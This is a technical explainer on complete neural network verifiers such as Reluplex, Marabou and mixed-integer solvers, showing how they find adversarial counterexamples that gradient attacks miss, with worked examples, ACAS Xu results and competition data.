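# Complete neural network verifiers as generators of adversarial counterexamples

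## What a verifier is asked and what it returns

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Its methods come from program verification, the older field of proving software correct. Demand for them grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a small, deliberate change to an input can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. Testing can find these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, but cannot show that none remain. A complete verifier takes a network and a requirement and tries either to prove that no permitted input breaks the requirement or to return one that does. When it returns an input, it serves as a generator of adversarial examples. Attack methods also generate them, usually much faster, but cannot prove that none exist.

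### Properties, margins and verdicts

Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

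A property consists of a set X of permitted inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Verifiers search for an input in X whose output violates the condition. The condition can be expressed as a single number, the margin m(x), which is positive where the property holds and zero or negative where the network violates it. The verifier then has to determine whether any x in X has m(x) ≤ 0. A proposed input is only a candidate until running the network on it confirms that m(x) ≤ 0, which makes it a counterexample. This check matters because many solvers reason about a relaxation, a simpler and looser model of the network that contains all its true behaviours and some false ones. A candidate that violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network is spurious. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical response,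 which is to refine the relaxation and reason again.

The most studied property is local robustness, which means that all inputs within a given distance of a chosen input get the same predicted class. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced the Reluplex solver, measure the distance as the largest change to any single coordinate, so the permitted inputs form a box of radius δ around the chosen point. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Meng and colleagues warn that proving robustness within a negligible distance shows little about real robustness, while a very large δ admits inputs so different from the original that a new label would be reasonable.

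Properties need not involve images or small changes. Katz and colleagues took theirs from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers had explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property covers an intruder directly ahead and closing. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly head-on. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is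 at least 960. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the margin is the clear-of-conflict score minus the lowest of the other four. If the margin fell to zero or below anywhere in that region, the system could advise an aircraft flying straight at another to hold its course. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these did not establish what a continuous function does between the simulated points.

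The names of the verdicts come from satisfiability solving, the branch of computer science that asks whether a set of constraints has any solution. SAT means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT that none does, so SAT is the bad news. A verifier can also reach its time limit or give up, and the question then stays open. Katz and colleagues met every one of these outcomes on ACAS Xu:

- The head-on property came back UNSAT on all 42 networks they tried.
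- A property that caps the clear-of-conflict score when a much slower intruder is far away came back UNSAT on 41 networks and timed out on four.
- A property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory in that same situation came back SAT on 35 networks out of 36.

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is distant. A SAT verdict proves that the network violates the property as written, but people still have to decide whether that property is the right one. Robustness verdicts also depend on the chosen distance. At one test point, Reluplex found a counterexample within δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that none existed within δ = 0.025.

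A verifier is sound if it never declares UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always reaches one of the two verdicts. Both words fit an algorithm better than they fit a running program. Katz and colleagues prove their procedure sound and complete on paper, then concede that their implementation, which uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, does not guarantee soundness. Plenty of useful tools are incomplete by design. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, list one called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack, then tries a quick proof, and answers "unknown" if both fail. A falsifier goes no further than the attack: it searches for counterexamples and can never prove that there are none. (SobolBox,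 a falsifier in the same contest, does answer UNSAT when its estimate of the output range stays clear of the violation. Its own developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".)

### Why one verdict is easy to check

Anyone can check a SAT verdict by confirming that the returned x lies in X, running the network on it, and seeing whether the output meets the bad condition. This requires no trust in the solver or knowledge of how it works, and it takes one prediction except in borderline cases where rounding error matters. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves a bound on how many digits a counterexample needs, so checking one also takes little computation in principle.

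An UNSAT verdict is a claim about every point in X, usually infinitely many, and a single run of the network checks only one. The evidence therefore has to be an argument by cases. Sälzer and Lange (2021) show in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that fixing each ReLU as active or inactive leaves a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The verdict is SAT if any of these programs has a solution and UNSAT if none does. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. Good verifiers rule out enormous blocks of patterns at a time, but they still have to account for every pattern.

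Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed input is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

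Some verifiers now produce a certificate for UNSAT that a separate, simpler program can check. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the certificate is usually a tree that branches at every case split, with a vector of numbers at each leaf showing that the remaining linear constraints contradict one another. These certificates can become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that those of Marabou, a widely used verifier, grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and the competition's organisers still list compulsory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal. Most users of an UNSAT verdict are therefore trusting a large, heavily optimised program, and *Neural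 Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that such programs are usually too complex to verify.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard cheap alternative is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack computes how the margin changes with each input coordinate, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and brings the result back into the permitted set if it has strayed outside. When the permitted set is a box, one step reads

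xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − η · sign(∇m(xₖ)) )

where xₖ is the input after k steps, ∇m is the gradient of the margin, sign keeps only its direction in each coordinate, η is the step size, and Π clips each coordinate to its limits. Papers on attacks usually write the same rule as an ascent on a loss function, with a plus sign, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) does; putting the negative of the margin in place of the loss gives the version above. The attack succeeds as soon as it reaches a permitted input with m ≤ 0.

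PGD follows the slope from its starting point, so it can end up where every small step weakens the attack, even though a counterexample exists elsewhere. Attackers therefore start from a random point, which *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) defines as a uniform draw from the permitted range, and repeat the run from several such points. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains that this is meant to keep the optimiser from getting stuck in local minima. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two attention layer designs in vision models, three random starts per input raised the attack's success rate on all four image datasets.

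How much to rely on restarts depends on the shape of the margin. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), Madry's group restarted PGD from many points around the same input and found many widely scattered local maxima of the loss with very similar values. They took this as a sign that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack could, and called it the "ultimate" first-order adversary. They observed this pattern in the networks they trained, and it is easy to construct a network where it doesn't hold.

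### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, permitted to range over [−1, 1], whose single output is its own margin:

m(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

Up to x = 0.5 the ReLU is inactive and m(x) = 1 + 0.5x, which rises from 0.5 at x = −1 to 1.25. Beyond 0.5 the ReLU is active and m(x) = 3 − 3.5x, which crosses zero at x = 6/7 (about 0.857) and falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The counterexamples are the inputs from 6/7 to 1, a fourteenth of the permitted range. At x = 0.9, for example, the ReLU outputs 0.4 and the margin is 1 + 0.45 − 1.6 = −0.15.

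A complete verifier can settle this by solving two linear problems, one for each state of the ReLU. When the ReLU is inactive, the smallest margin is 0.5, so that case contains no counterexample. When it is active, the smallest margin is −0.5, at x = 1, so the verdict is SAT. If the permitted range had stopped at 0.8, the two minima would have been 0.5 and 0.2 and the verdict UNSAT, which no amount of sampling could have established.

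PGD fails from the natural starting point, x = 0. The slope there is +0.5, so PGD moves left to lower the margin. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches −1 on the tenth step, where the margin is 0.5. It stays there because every further step would leave the permitted range, and the projection returns it to −1. More steps or a different step size would not help, because the slope is the same at every start below 0.5 and PGD moves left from all of them. From any start above 0.5, it moves right and reaches the counterexamples.

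A uniform random start therefore succeeds only if it falls above 0.5, which has a probability of 1/4. Ten independent restarts all miss with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, even though this network's counterexamples can be found by hand. Gradient steps still help, since ten random guesses without them would all miss about 48% of the time. Sixteen restarts reduce the chance of a miss to about 1%, but in higher dimensions adding restarts can become impractical. If an input had ten coordinates and each had to start in its own favourable quarter, a run would succeed about once in a million tries. The example also shows the problem with local optima that have dissimilar values. The attack can stop at −1, where the margin is 0.5, or at 1, where it is −0.5, and only the second is a violation.

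### The yearly competition

The field's main public comparison of verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, combines the 45 networks with the ten properties from the Reluplex paper into 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Entrants receive networks in the ONNX file format and properties in the VNN-LIB format, which describes the counterexample to look for. The organisers run the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, whether a counterexample or a proof, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong verdict.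 The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100. Under this penalty, a tool that declared UNSAT whenever its attack found no counterexample would gain points only if it were right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers generally do not know the true answer, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run.

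## Satisfiability solvers: Reluplex and Marabou

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends satisfiability solving from true-or-false statements to constraints over numbers. In an SMT solver, a search engine chooses between cases, such as "this ReLU is active", and an arithmetic solver checks whether the resulting constraints have a solution. For a neural network, the weighted sums, the limits on the inputs and the condition m(x) ≤ 0 are all linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, handles these constraints well, but it cannot handle the ReLUs directly.

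A general-purpose solver can treat every ReLU as an either-or statement and search through the combinations, but this scales badly. Katz and colleagues tried this on two ACAS Xu networks with eight simple queries, each asking whether one output could reach a given value. All eight had solutions, and each solver got four hours per query. Of four SMT solvers, two found no solutions and the other two found two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three queries in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Katz and colleagues found from its logs that it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and failed whenever it could not.

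Reluplex, whose name joins ReLU and simplex, solved all eight queries, seven of them in under ten seconds. It first uses simplex to solve the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. If the solution breaks a ReLU constraint, Reluplex tries to repair it and splits on a ReLU only after several repairs have failed.

### Reluplex on the example network

The one-input network from the previous section has the margin m(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. Reluplex gives the ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and turns the search for a counterexample into these constraints:

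b = x − 0.5

m = 1 + 0.5x − 4f

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, f ≥ 0, m ≤ 0

The remaining requirement, f = max(0, b), is the one that simplex ignores. The run then goes as follows.

1. **Simplex finds a linear solution.** It starts from x = 0 and f = 0, where m = 1, which is too high. Raising f lowers m, so simplex rewrites the second equation as f = 0.25 + 0.125x − 0.25m and sets m to 0, which gives f = 0.25. Every linear constraint now holds, but b is −0.5, so the true ReLU output is 0. The candidate x = 0 is spurious, since the real network has a margin of 1 there.

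2. **Reluplex repairs the ReLU.** It can change f to match b or b to match f. Setting f to 0 sends m back to 1, and simplex has to raise f again, which leads straight back to the same spurious candidate. Raising b to 0.25 works better. It moves x to 0.75, but f depends on x while m stays at 0, so f rises to about 0.344 and the two still disagree. Three more repairs of the same sort move x to 0.844, 0.855 and 0.857. Each one shrinks the mismatch by a factor of eight, so x closes in on 6/7 without ever reaching it.

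3. **Reluplex splits.** Katz and colleagues' implementation counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits when the count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. Here the four changes to b, plus the rewriting of the equations that made b adjustable, add up to five.

4. **The active case has a solution.** With f = b, the margin becomes 3 − 3.5x. Simplex lowers it to 0 and stops at x = 6/7, where f = 5/14. All the constraints hold, including the ReLU, so the verdict is SAT.

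5. **The inactive case has none.** With f = 0 the margin is 1 + 0.5x, which never falls below 0.5. Reluplex needs to examine this case only if it tries it before the active one, because a single solution ends the search.

The answer, x = 6/7, lies exactly on the edge of the violating region. A satisfiability solver looks for any point that meets the constraints, so it need not return x = 1, where the violation is largest. This makes its answers sensitive to rounding, since a tiny numerical error can put an input with a margin of exactly zero on the wrong side of the edge. To limit such errors, Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex pivots and rebuilt the equations when it exceeded one millionth.

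In practice Reluplex would not have needed the split. The rewritten equation f = 0.25 + 0.125x − 0.25m, together with x ≥ −1 and m ≤ 0, implies that f is at least 0.125. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so Reluplex can rule out the inactive case without checking it separately. This technique, called bound tightening, accounts for much of the method's speed. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

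They also describe a shortcut that helps only with finding counterexamples. If a ReLU's input can dip just slightly below zero, the solver may ignore those negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original problem, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a counterexample, because one could exist in the range it ignored.

### The ACAS Xu experiment of 2017

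Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, though not every property on every network. Each time below is the total over all the networks with the given verdict.

| Property | Verdict | Time (hours) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score stays below a limit | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst-scored advisory | 35 SAT | 22.9 | 284,515 |
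| | 1 UNSAT | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| 3. Head-on intruder: clear of conflict is not the best-scored advisory | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: the same | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Nearby intruder from the left: strong right | 1 UNSAT | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 UNSAT | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
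| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 SAT | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 UNSAT | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Distant intruder, a different region: clear of conflict | 1 UNSAT | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The solver took about 39 minutes on average to find each of the 35 acceptable violations of property 2. The counterexample to property 8 took eleven hours to find but was more useful, because it showed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, so the solver confirmed a known fault, which Katz and colleagues expected to fix by retraining the network.

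In a smaller test, Reluplex checked local robustness around five input points of one network. It found counterexamples within a distance of 0.05 at two of the points and proved the other three robust up to 0.1. The longest proof took about four hours, while the three counterexample searches at one of the vulnerable points each took less than four minutes. Repeating such queries at different distances also gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest change that alters the advisory.

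Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 competition, 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances were SAT, and Ladner and colleagues report that several tools found each of those counterexamples within the limit of about two minutes per instance. The whole benchmark had a time limit of six hours, whereas Reluplex took roughly 244 hours on the queries it finished in 2017. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of queries overlap but are not identical (the original experiment had 171), and most of the 2026 tools ran on graphics processors. The speed-up is also not due to satisfiability solving alone, since some of the newer tools, including NNV, look for a counterexample by simulation before attempting a proof.

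### What Marabou added

Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, and its developers have since replaced most of the original method. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still alternates between linear reasoning and case splits but does more work before each split.

Reluplex derived bounds from the current simplex equations. Marabou also keeps a model of the network's layers and propagates the input bounds through them, layer by layer, to bound every neuron. It repeats this for each new combination of ReLU cases, since fixing one ReLU often narrows the range of those in later layers. By default it uses a method known as DeepPoly or CROWN, which tracks each neuron's bounds as linear functions of earlier values instead of plain numbers.

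Marabou can also spread a query over many processors. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, called split-and-conquer, which divides the query into smaller ones by either splitting input ranges or fixing ReLUs. Splitting an input between 0 and 4, for example, gives one query on 0 to 2 and another on 2 to 4. Each piece gets a time limit, and any piece that exceeds it is split again with a longer limit (*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, 2020). A single SAT answer settles the original query, but proving UNSAT requires every piece to return UNSAT. Splitting input ranges works best when there are few inputs, so Marabou does this by default only for networks with ten inputs or fewer, such as the ACAS Xu networks.

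A second parallel mode runs the same query on every processor, each with a different random seed. This is useful only because Marabou's current version searches for counterexamples partly at random.

### The sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex's repairs have no overall direction. In the example, resetting f to 0 led straight back to the starting point, and on a larger network repairing one ReLU can break others. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replace the repairs with a cost that measures how far a candidate is from respecting all the ReLUs at once. The error of one ReLU is

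E = min(f − b, f)

where f − b is its error if it is active and f its error if it is inactive. Adding these errors over all the ReLUs gives the sum of infeasibilities. Their solver, DeepSoI, minimises this sum within a relaxation in which f may lie anywhere in a triangle. If l and u are the lowest and highest values that b can take, with l below zero and u above it, the triangle is

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

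Inside the triangle relaxation, no error can be negative, so the errors sum to zero exactly when every ReLU constraint holds. A candidate whose errors sum to zero is therefore a real counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic.

The sum is awkward to minimise directly because each term switches between two formulas. DeepSoI therefore fixes a phase, active or inactive, for every ReLU, which makes the cost linear, and searches over the choices of phase. In the example b ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the third inequality becomes f ≤ 0.25b + 0.375, which the spurious candidate x = 0, f = 0.25 satisfies with equality. Since b is negative there, DeepSoI starts with the ReLU inactive and minimises f, which cannot go below 0.25 because any smaller value would make the margin positive. It then flips the ReLU to active and minimises f − b, which reaches zero for every x between 6/7 and 1, giving a counterexample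 without any case split.

On a real network, DeepSoI picks a ReLU at random, flips its phase and solves the linear problem again. It always keeps a flip that lowers the cost. It keeps a flip that raises the cost with probability exp(−β × increase), so that the search can escape a local minimum. With Wu and colleagues' setting of β = 10, an increase of 0.25 has about an 8% chance of acceptance. In their main experiments, the solver ended this search after two rejected flips and split on the ReLU with the largest running estimate of how strongly its flips had changed the cost.

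DeepSoI was tested on 990 queries, with a one-hour limit for each, over 11 networks that classify digits, photographs and traffic signs or steer a taxiing aircraft. Adding it to an otherwise identical solver raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711, and a new rule for choosing splits raised it to 730. A mixed-integer encoding run on Gurobi solved 673, a much better result than Gurobi's in 2017.

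Much of DeepSoI's gain came from finding counterexamples. It performed about as well as ERAN, a leading verifier of the time, on UNSAT queries and much better on SAT ones. A separate experiment on 360 queries varied how many rejected flips the solver allowed before splitting. Raising the limit from one to six increased the number of counterexamples found from 192 to 207 and reduced the number of proofs from 91 to 89, so searching longer at each step mainly helps on SAT queries.

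Wu and colleagues also checked whether an attack would have found the same inputs. They ran AutoAttack, a strong combination of adversarial attacks, on 40 digit images for each of three networks and recorded the smallest change that fooled the network. They then used their solver to look for a successful change 2% smaller, and kept shrinking the limit until the solver proved that none existed or ran for 30 minutes without an answer. The solver found a smaller change than the attack did in 53.3% of the 120 cases, with a reduction of 26.3% on average and 58% at most. This is good evidence that attacks overstate robustness on small digit classifiers, but weaker evidence about finding violations without an attack's help, because the solver started from the attack's result and targeted the class the attack had already reached.

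### Where a counterexample appears in a run

Marabou can return SAT before it splits. At each set of case choices, it first tightens the bounds, which can rule the case out but cannot produce an input. It then solves the relaxed problem, and if the solution satisfies every ReLU, it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise Marabou runs the random phase search, which finds a counterexample if the cost reaches zero. If that also fails, Marabou splits and repeats the process on the smaller cases. Wu, Isac and colleagues describe no gradient attack before this sequence, so Marabou's counterexamples come from the solver itself. The 2022 paper left the use of DeepSoI as a stand-alone attack for future work.

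How long a solver takes to find a counterexample on a SAT query depends heavily on luck, because one that happens to try the right case early finishes almost at once, whatever its general speed. In the 2024 paper's comparison with an early version of Marabou, the new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of 745 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Some of those queries test whether a robot's navigation network can trap it in an endless loop. On one of them, the new version found a counterexample in half a second instead of 1,763 seconds, but on another it took 25.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

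The robot queries are also among the clearest cases of a solver finding counterexamples that attacks had missed. To search for loops in the robot's path, researchers encoded one copy of the navigation network for each time step and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based and other optimisation methods found none, and some of these loops later occurred in the real world.

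Marabou finished second in the 2023 competition, the best result of any tool that ran without a graphics processor. It solved 594 instances, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 721. Wu, Isac and colleagues say Marabou trailed tools that use graphics processors most on larger networks, and they list support for graphics processors as future work. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the same version of Marabou, but the tool is not among the thirteen in the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, still uses the SMT approach. It keeps the search engine of a satisfiability solver, which learns from failed cases, but replaces simplex with fast bound calculations on a graphics processor.

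## Mixed-integer programming and the smallest adversarial change

A satisfiability solver stops at the first input it finds that breaks the property. Users often want a particular one, such as the input with the worst violation or the one closest to where they started. Mixed-integer programming can find either. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the solver minimises a chosen quantity over all the solutions. Good general-purpose solvers exist, such as Gurobi, so the verifier mainly has to translate the network into the right form.

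### Encoding a ReLU with a 0/1 variable

Take a ReLU with input b and output f, and suppose b always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ b − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into f ≤ 0, so f is 0 and the ReLU is inactive. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth into f ≤ b, which together with the second makes f equal to b, so the ReLU is active. In each case, the other upper bound on f holds because b stays within its bounds. If b cannot change sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning that it has the same state for every permitted input, and it needs no extra variable.

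In the one-input example network, b = x − 0.5 runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the whole network becomes:

b = x − 0.5

m = 1 + 0.5x − 4f

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ 0.5a, f ≤ b + 1.5(1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

Only the last line is difficult. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that this program restricts f to exactly the triangle that DeepSoI uses. A mixed-integer solver starts with this relaxation and, where a comes out as a fraction, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

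### The worst input and the closest one

The solver finds the worst violation by minimising the margin m. In the example, the minimum of the relaxation is at x = 1, with f = 0.5, a = 1 and m = −0.5. Because a is a whole number, this is a true behaviour of the network. No other input can have a lower margin, since the relaxation includes every true behaviour. The search therefore ends without a split.

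Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use this objective for verification in general. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. They also show how to encode a property with several conditions as extra network layers, so that one minimisation covers them all. The size of the worst violation can matter too, for instance when a network's outputs set the levels of generators in a power grid.

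To find the closest counterexample to x = 0, the solver keeps m ≤ 0 as a constraint and instead minimises the distance d, where d ≥ x and d ≥ −x. The relaxation now returns x = 0 with f = 0.25, the same spurious candidate that Reluplex found first. This solution has a = 0.5, but a must be 0 or 1, so the solver tries both values. As before, the inactive case has no counterexample and the active case has none nearer than x = 6/7, so 6/7 is the smallest change that breaks the property.

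The same construction works for images. A single d can bound the change to every pixel, which gives the distance most robustness papers use. Minimising the sum of the pixel changes takes one extra variable per pixel, and minimising the straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a slightly different solver.

If the starting input is safe, a closest counterexample always has a margin of exactly zero, because if the margin were negative, a slightly smaller change would also work. Such a counterexample is therefore as sensitive to rounding as Reluplex's answer was, and minimising the margin instead is safer.

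### Counterexamples before the search ends

During a run, the solver tracks the value of the best feasible solution found so far and a bound that no solution can beat. It finishes when the two meet. Suppose that, while searching for the closest counterexample, it finds x = 0.9 first. That input is already a counterexample, so the solver can return it even if time then runs out. The bound would show how much closer another counterexample might still be.

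If the user only wants to know whether a counterexample exists, the solver can stop at the first solution with m ≤ 0. Bunel and colleagues simplify the search further by treating the best known margin as zero from the start, so the solver discards any case whose lower bound is positive.

How long a proof takes depends mostly on the bounds l and u. If the example's permitted range is cut to −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.8, the property holds with a smallest margin of 0.2. If the solver keeps the old upper bound of 0.5, the relaxation's minimum is −0.4, a spurious violation that the solver must split to remove. With the correct upper bound of 0.3, the minimum is 0.2, which proves the property immediately. The loose bound adds one split here, but in a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs the splits multiply.

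Computing bounds takes time too. Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds get looser with depth because it takes the worst case for each incoming value separately. Solving a linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first, then solve linear programs only for ReLUs whose input sign is still undetermined. On one digit classifier, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Skipping interval arithmetic raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, not just those near the test image, raised it to 58 seconds, excluding an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric bound, as three earlier verifiers had done, raised it to about 4,600 seconds.

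### What the solver found and PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. All the networks were trained for robustness, either on PGD examples or by minimising a provable bound on the worst-case error. The permitted change is per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "vulnerable" columns include images that the network misclassifies without any change, and the last column gives the difference between them as a number of images.

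| Network and training | ReLUs | Permitted change | Images with exact verdict | Vulnerable (PGD) | Vulnerable (solver) | Missed by PGD, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large convolutional, bound | 48,064 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 11 |
| Digits, small convolutional, bound | 4,804 | 0.1 | 100% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 |
| Digits, small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 0.1 | 97.00% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 11 |
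| Digits, fully connected, PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 100% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 |
| Digits, fully connected, bound | 500 | 0.1 | 83.55% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 285 |
| Digits, small convolutional, bound | 4,804 | 0.2 | 100% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 |
| Digits, large convolutional, bound | 48,064 | 0.3 | 99.93% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 442 |
| Digits, small convolutional, bound | 4,804 | 0.3 | 100% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 |
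| Digits, small convolutional, bound | 4,804 | 0.4 | 100% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 |
| Photographs, small convolutional, bound | 6,244 | 2/255 | 99.64% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 161 |
| Photographs, residual, bound | 107,496 | 8/255 | 99.69% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77 |

The solver found a counterexample for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for others. The totals include images the network misclassifies without any change, which count as successes for any attack and make the gap look modest at a permitted change of 0.1. Of the other vulnerable images, PGD missed about 11% for the small bound-trained digit network at 0.1, and about 43% for its counterpart at 0.4.

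Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random start per image and looked at which images it missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest successful change was well below the permitted limit, but its success rate fell sharply as that change approached the limit. This fits the one-input example, where the nearest counterexample is 6/7 of the way to the edge and a random start succeeds only a quarter of the time. More restarts would probably have found some of the missed counterexamples. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could train a network to have its counterexamples just inside the limit, so that it looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable.

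The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The two small convolutional digit networks at 0.1 have identical architectures, but the bound-trained one had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the PGD-trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. The residual network took 15 seconds, with about 1,900 unstable ReLUs out of more than 100,000. The slowest network in the table was the fully connected one, which took 312 seconds with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable. Setting 80% of its first-layer weights and a quarter of its second-layer weights to zero cut the time to 70 seconds and the timeouts from 16% of images to 3%, and raised its ordinary error rate only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

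The number of counterexamples found also depends on the solver. On the small bound-trained digit network at 0.1, Gurobi resolved every image. GLPK, an open-source solver, timed out on almost 4% of them and found only 3.50% to be vulnerable, fewer than PGD did. A complete method with a time limit can therefore find fewer violations than a plain attack.

### How close attacks come to the smallest change

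Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, had found the smallest change by binary search rather than by minimising the distance directly. They used Reluplex to check whether a counterexample existed within a given distance, and halved the remaining interval after each check until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. They started each search from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to look for a small successful change.

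Their network was tiny, with three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and classified digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 searches for each combination of network and distance measure. When they measured the largest change to any pixel, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the attack's average change was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. The attack was within about 12% of the optimum on average. Reluplex had much more difficulty when they measured the sum of the pixel changes, and finished only six searches.

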